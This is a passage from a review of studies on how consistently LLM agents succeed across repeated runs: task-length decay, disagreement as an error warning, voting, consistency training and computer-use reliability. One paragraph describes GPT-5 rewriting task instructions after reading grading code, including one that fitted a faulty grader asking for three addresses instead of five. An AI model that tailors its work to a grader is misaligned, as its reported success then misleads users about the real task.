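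| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores in software engineering fell by half, while those in document processing hardly changed. Khanal and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person the same time may need 15 to 25. A hazard rate per human minute would therefore differ greatly between the two fields even if the agent were equally reliable at each call.

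Full success fell from 76% of runs on the shortest tasks to 60%, 51% and 52% on the longer ones. Here too, success falls more slowly than exponentially when task length is measured in human minutes. Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability decays faster than exponentially. They cite Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of those lasting 30 to 120 minutes, where they expected 0.758⁴ = 33% from exponential decay. But this assumes that the longer tasks are only four times as long. By human time they are at least six times as long, which lowers the prediction to 19% or less. For the ten models together, the same rule predicts at most 20%, and the actual rate was 51%.

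The limits on each run may have exaggerated the drop. The program stopped a run once it had used 120,000 input tokens or reached a maximum number of steps, and runs on longer tasks are more likely to reach either limit.

They also argue that one error leads to another, citing the larger share of runs that ended before completing the first part of longer tasks. For GLM-4.5 Air, this share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. However, tasks of every length have about the same number of parts, so the first part of a long task is itself longer and probably harder. Early failures would therefore become more common even if errors were independent.

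### Variance across tasks

The study's Variance Amplification Factor compares the variance across longer tasks with the variance across shorter ones. It does not measure the variance between repeated runs. The factor was between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four strongest models and at most 1.26 for the other six. Khanal and colleagues call high amplification a signature of capability.

The pattern follows almost entirely from the average success rates. For an average success rate of *m*, the variance of a pass/fail result is *m*(1 − *m*). The last column of the table shows the ratio of this variance for the two longer groups of tasks to that for the two shorter ones.

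| Model | Success, under 30 min | Success, over 30 min | Reported factor | Factor expected from averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

As tasks get longer, a strong model's success rate falls from near 100% towards 50%, which raises its variance, while a weak model's falls from around 50% towards zero, which lowers it. The factor therefore gives little reason to prefer one of two models with the same success rates, although Khanal and colleagues advise choosing models with a high value.

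Their "meltdown" measure, which is meant to identify runs that lose coherence, also needs careful interpretation. It flags a run when the entropy of the tools used in five consecutive calls exceeds 1.711 bits, which happens exactly when those calls use at least four different tools. An agent stuck repeating one command has an entropy of zero, so the measure misses the most familiar kind of breakdown. DeepSeek V3 had the highest meltdown rate on the longest tasks, at 19%, and also one of the best scores, so its high rate may only mean that it used a wider range of tools.

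Khanal and colleagues report averages over the three repeats, but they have released the results of every run. Those results could be used to calculate the flip rate at each task length and test whether it peaks at the length where an agent succeeds half the time.

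## Attempts to use or reduce the variation

If an agent's runs disagree more often when it is likely to be wrong, a user can run a task several times and treat disagreement as a sign of possible error, even without knowing the right answer. Other methods are meant to reduce the variation by training the agent, rewriting its instructions or taking a vote at every step.

### Disagreement as a warning of failure

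Mehta compared four models' accuracy on HotpotQA questions where their ten runs followed few different action sequences with their accuracy on questions where the runs followed many. The table gives the accuracy for each group, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Model | At most two sequences | Four or more sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% (122) | 41.2% (66) |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% (141) | 53.1% (29) |
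| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% (155) | 60.3% (32) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% (61) | 64.7% (104) |

Hard questions could cause both the disagreement and the errors, so Mehta rated each question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models. On the 132 easy questions, the gap shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. On the 36 hard questions, three of the models did slightly worse when their runs were consistent, but this reversal disappeared with a grader that gave credit for partly matching words.

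After adjusting for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to its high accuracy, which leaves little variation to detect. With 200 questions, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.14, so Claude's difference from GPT-5 and Llama may be due to chance. The adjustment is probably too strict, because the difficulty rating includes the accuracy of the model under study.

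These controls matter more for explaining the link than for using it, because a warning that mostly detects difficulty still helps someone who doesn't know which questions are hard.

The warning is much more useful for some models than for others. For Gemini, the published rates imply that about 43 of the 200 questions had more than four sequences, and the most common answer was wrong on 31 of them. For Claude, the best signal was the spread of the answers. It flagged about 88 questions, but only 21 of those were answered wrongly, and it missed 12 other errors. Mehta chose the best signal for each model on the same questions used to test it, so the signals would probably perform worse on new questions.

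Disagreement between runs predicted errors better than the model's stated confidence. Mehta ran 100 questions five times each and compared disagreement with the confidence that Claude, GPT-5 and Llama reported after each run. Given one question the model got wrong and one it got right, disagreement identified the incorrectly answered question 65% to 74% of the time, while stated confidence did so 48% to 55% of the time.

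### Voting and abstaining

A user who runs a question several times can take the most common answer or accept an answer only if every run agrees. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows how many of a single run's wrong answers remain when all three runs must agree.

| Model | Accuracy, one run | Majority of three | All three agree | Questions answered | Wrong answers remaining |
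|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 62% |

Voting across three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points. With ten runs, it added 4.4 points for Llama and 2.0 for Claude, but slightly lowered Gemini's accuracy. Mehta suggests that an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path, so its errors are systematic.

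Arithmetic also explains much of the result. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote over three attempts is then right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). Voting raises a 70% chance of a correct answer to 78% but lowers a 30% chance to 22%, so gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. In both cases, the chance that two answers disagree falls from 42% for single attempts to 34% for majority votes. Voting can therefore make an agent more repeatable without making it more accurate.

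Abstaining when the three runs disagreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models. It also discarded many correct answers, because the majority answer to those questions would have been right 62% to 73% of the time.

The main limit is that runs can agree on a wrong answer. Mehta calls a question "consistent-wrong" if the ten runs used at most two action sequences and the most common answer was wrong, even if the ten answers were not identical. These questions made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. On hard questions, about 30% of the consistent-wrong answers were correct, but the grader marked them wrong because they were worded differently from the reference.

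Mehta attributes Gemini's poor result to a high consistent-wrong rate, but the rate was 9% of questions for Gemini and 10% for Claude. Gemini reached the same wrong answer by different paths more often than Claude did. All three Gemini runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of questions, nearly twice its consistent-wrong rate. For Gemini, disagreement in actions was a better sign of a wrong answer than disagreement in answers.

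Mehta presents agreement as a method that needs no labelled calibration data, and it matched a standard method that sets its threshold on labelled questions. But unanimous answers were 88% accurate for GPT-5 and 73% accurate for Gemini, so a user would need questions with known answers to learn how accurate they are for a given model.

Three runs cost $0.03 to $0.15 per question, three times as much as one. Because the agent often abstains, it uses nearly five Claude runs for each question it answers. Requiring five GPT-5 runs to agree raised accuracy to 90.2%, but the agent then answered only 48% of questions and used more than ten runs per answer. On coding tasks like those of Bjarnason and colleagues, three runs would use about 1.3 million tokens. The answers would also be harder to compare, since two different code changes can both be correct.

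### Training an agent to be consistent

Abichandani and colleagues trained agents using Recursive Semantic Divergence, their estimate of how much two runs will disagree from the current turn onwards. The model attempted tasks repeatedly, and training reinforced attempts with low predicted disagreement. A program could also check the estimate during a run and pause the run when it rises, but their experiments used the estimate for training instead.

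The study tested four small Qwen models on two benchmarks, with eight runs of each of eight tasks. It measured how far and how quickly each run progressed, then divided the standard deviation across runs by the mean. This relative spread fell in seven of the eight settings. The last column of the table shows the estimated change in absolute spread, calculated by multiplying the relative spread by the mean.

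| Benchmark | Model | Relative spread before | After | Approximate change in absolute spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.90 | 0.44 | −39% |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.28 | −24% |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.74 | 0.66 | −2% |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.76 | 0.74 | +1% |
| τ²-bench | Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.32 | 0.91 | −6% |
| τ²-bench | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.89 | +27% |
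| τ²-bench | Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.44 | 0.36 | −13% |
| τ²-bench | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5% |

The last column is rough because the published ratios are probably averages over tasks. Even so, it suggests that much of the improvement came from better performance rather than less variation. Average final progress rose in all eight settings, and a higher mean lowers the relative spread even if the runs differ as much as before.

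The opposite happened on one τ²-bench task with Qwen-2.5-7B. Average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. Together with the reported standard deviations, this suggests that successes dropped from three in eight runs to one. The standard deviation fell because more runs failed, but it rose relative to the mean, which fell faster. Abichandani and colleagues take this as a sign that their training can reinforce failure, but a change this small could also be chance.

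In direct measurements on Qwen-2.5-7B, the new method lowered disagreement between runs from 0.67 to 0.32 on ToolSandbox but left it at about 0.87 on τ²-bench. Training the same model to copy expert runs worked better on τ²-bench. It lowered disagreement to 0.80 and raised average progress from 0.31 to 0.46, whereas the new method raised progress to 0.35.

The method adds no runs once training is complete, but it requires substantial preparation. Preparation for τ²-bench involved 30 runs of each of 13 tasks, which made 435 pairs of runs per task for GPT-4.1 to label. Training the agent also requires access to the model's weights, and the scoring network may need retraining for a new kind of task.

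The reward also doesn't depend on success, so an agent that always gave the same useless reply would score perfectly. Abichandani and colleagues think their models avoided this because they were already reasonably capable when training began.

### What made computer-use agents more repeatable

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested several interventions on 361 OSWorld tasks, running each task three times per condition. They compared conditions task by task with two statistical tests. McNemar's test counts the tasks that changed between succeeding in all three runs and not doing so. The Wilcoxon test compares the number of successes on each task, so it can also detect a change from one success to two.

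One condition removed randomness from three small models by setting the temperature to 0 and using batch-invariant software, which stops server load from changing the results. In a further condition, the agent also followed a plan it had written in advance and reused in every run. The table gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Model | Random sampling | No randomness | No randomness, fixed plan |
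|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9%, 22.2% | 29.3%, 16.6% | 31.3%, 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6%, 12.5% | 25.9%, 18.0% | 26.2%, 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3%, 15.2% | 29.0%, 20.5% | 26.4%, 16.9% |

Removing the models' randomness helped two of them and hurt the third, and all three changes were statistically significant. After one success, OpenCUA's chance of succeeding in the other two runs rose from 55% to 69%, while Qwen's fell from 67% to 57%. Results still varied, presumably because of differences on the desktop, such as a window opening a little later in one run, but the study didn't record and replay the screens to confirm this.

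The other interventions used three stronger models with random sampling left on. The table shows the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries after "try again" | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
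| Retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, with a refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

The cosmetic changes included a different wallpaper, cursor size and dock position. Only Claude's drop was statistically clear.

Clearer instructions helped all three models. Kimi's gain was clear only in the number of successes per task. Its average success rate rose from 50.8% to 55.5%, but its chance of repeating a success in the other two runs stayed at about 70%. GPT-5's chance of repeating a success rose from 79% to 85%.

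Some of these gains came from fitting the instructions to the grader. GPT-5 rewrote each instruction after reading the code that grades the task, and the researchers corrected 25 rewrites that had made a task impossible or trivial. One task asked for five addresses, but a faulty grader accepted only three. The rewritten instruction asked for three, and the agent went from failing all three runs to passing all three. A user's own clarification would not include information about the grader.

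In the retry conditions, the agent could try up to five more times if the benchmark's grader rejected its first attempt, so a single "run" could contain six attempts. Feedback from a simulated user helped more than simply saying the attempt had failed. When asked to make Times New Roman the default font, GPT-5 first changed it only for the open document. The simulated user explained that they wanted it for all new documents, and the next attempt succeeded. Most users don't have a grader that can check the work against a known correct result.

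Plans based on earlier runs also relied on the grader to identify which runs had succeeded. The plans helped GPT-5 and, at first, Kimi, but their first version made Claude less reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude often worked through code, and that the system that wrote the plans missed the effects because they didn't show on the screen.

### Voting at every step

Voting can be far more effective when it corrects errors before they affect the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

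They made every move a separate request to GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The program collected answers until one led every other by *k* votes. If each answer is right with probability *a* and all wrong answers are the same, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *a*)/*a*)ᵏ)

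If *a* is 99.9%, a system that takes a single answer per move has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which required more than three million answers, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

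The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In a test on 10,000 positions, two separate sets of answers had no errors on the same position. In the full run, however, a few positions caused repeated errors, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The program discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which reduced these shared errors.

This kind of voting needs short answers because the program counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly. Matching is easy when the answer is a disk and two pegs, but a step in a coding task may have many correct answers that look different. Suppose 60% of answers are correct but divided equally among six wordings, while the other 40% all make the same mistake. If winning requires a lead of three votes, the mistake would win more than 90% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could group equivalent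 answers, but the grouping could introduce errors.

Larger steps cause the same difficulty, because two answers count as votes for the same result only if all their decisions match. The system was also given the strategy for the puzzle, so the experiment tested whether it could carry out a plan rather than make one. Part of the success may come from giving the model only the current position in each request, so that it never saw its earlier errors. Seeing such errors lowered accuracy in the addition experiments of Sinha and colleagues.

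### The case for keeping some variation

Variation can be very useful to a user who can check results and try again. GPT-5, in a scaffold called Agent S3, solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

Agents may solve more tasks by starting fresh after a failure than by continuing in the same session. In the retry experiment, GPT-5 succeeded on 64.5% of tasks with up to six attempts in the same session. This is only roughly comparable to the 78% for fresh starts because the number of attempts differs. One possible reason for the gap is that a failed attempt leaves its text in the context and its changes on the desktop when the session continues.

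Retrying a fully repeatable agent under identical conditions would not help, because it would make the same mistake again. Its runs would also never disagree, so the user could not use disagreement as a warning. In 69 cases in Mehta's data, a model's ten runs on a hard question followed four or more different action sequences. At least one run was right in 27 of those cases.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also argue that removing randomness makes agents less able to adapt to small changes in their surroundings. They didn't test this directly, because they changed the desktop only for models that used random sampling and removed randomness only from other models, on an unchanged desktop.

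They also name fields where repeatable behaviour matters for safety, including aircraft, car and medical software. Repeatable faults are easier to trace, but to find out what an agent did in a past run, an auditor needs a complete record of its outputs and tool results, whether or not the agent is repeatable. One test is enough to predict what a repeatable agent will do next only if the conditions stay the same, and even a different wallpaper or a slower window can change the input.

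When an agent works unattended, the choice between using and reducing variation depends on whether a failed attempt can do harm. A coding agent can make several different attempts in separate copies of a project and apply only a change that passes the tests. An agent that sends emails can also write several drafts, but no automatic test can reliably identify the one the user would have approved, and the user can't take back a sent message.
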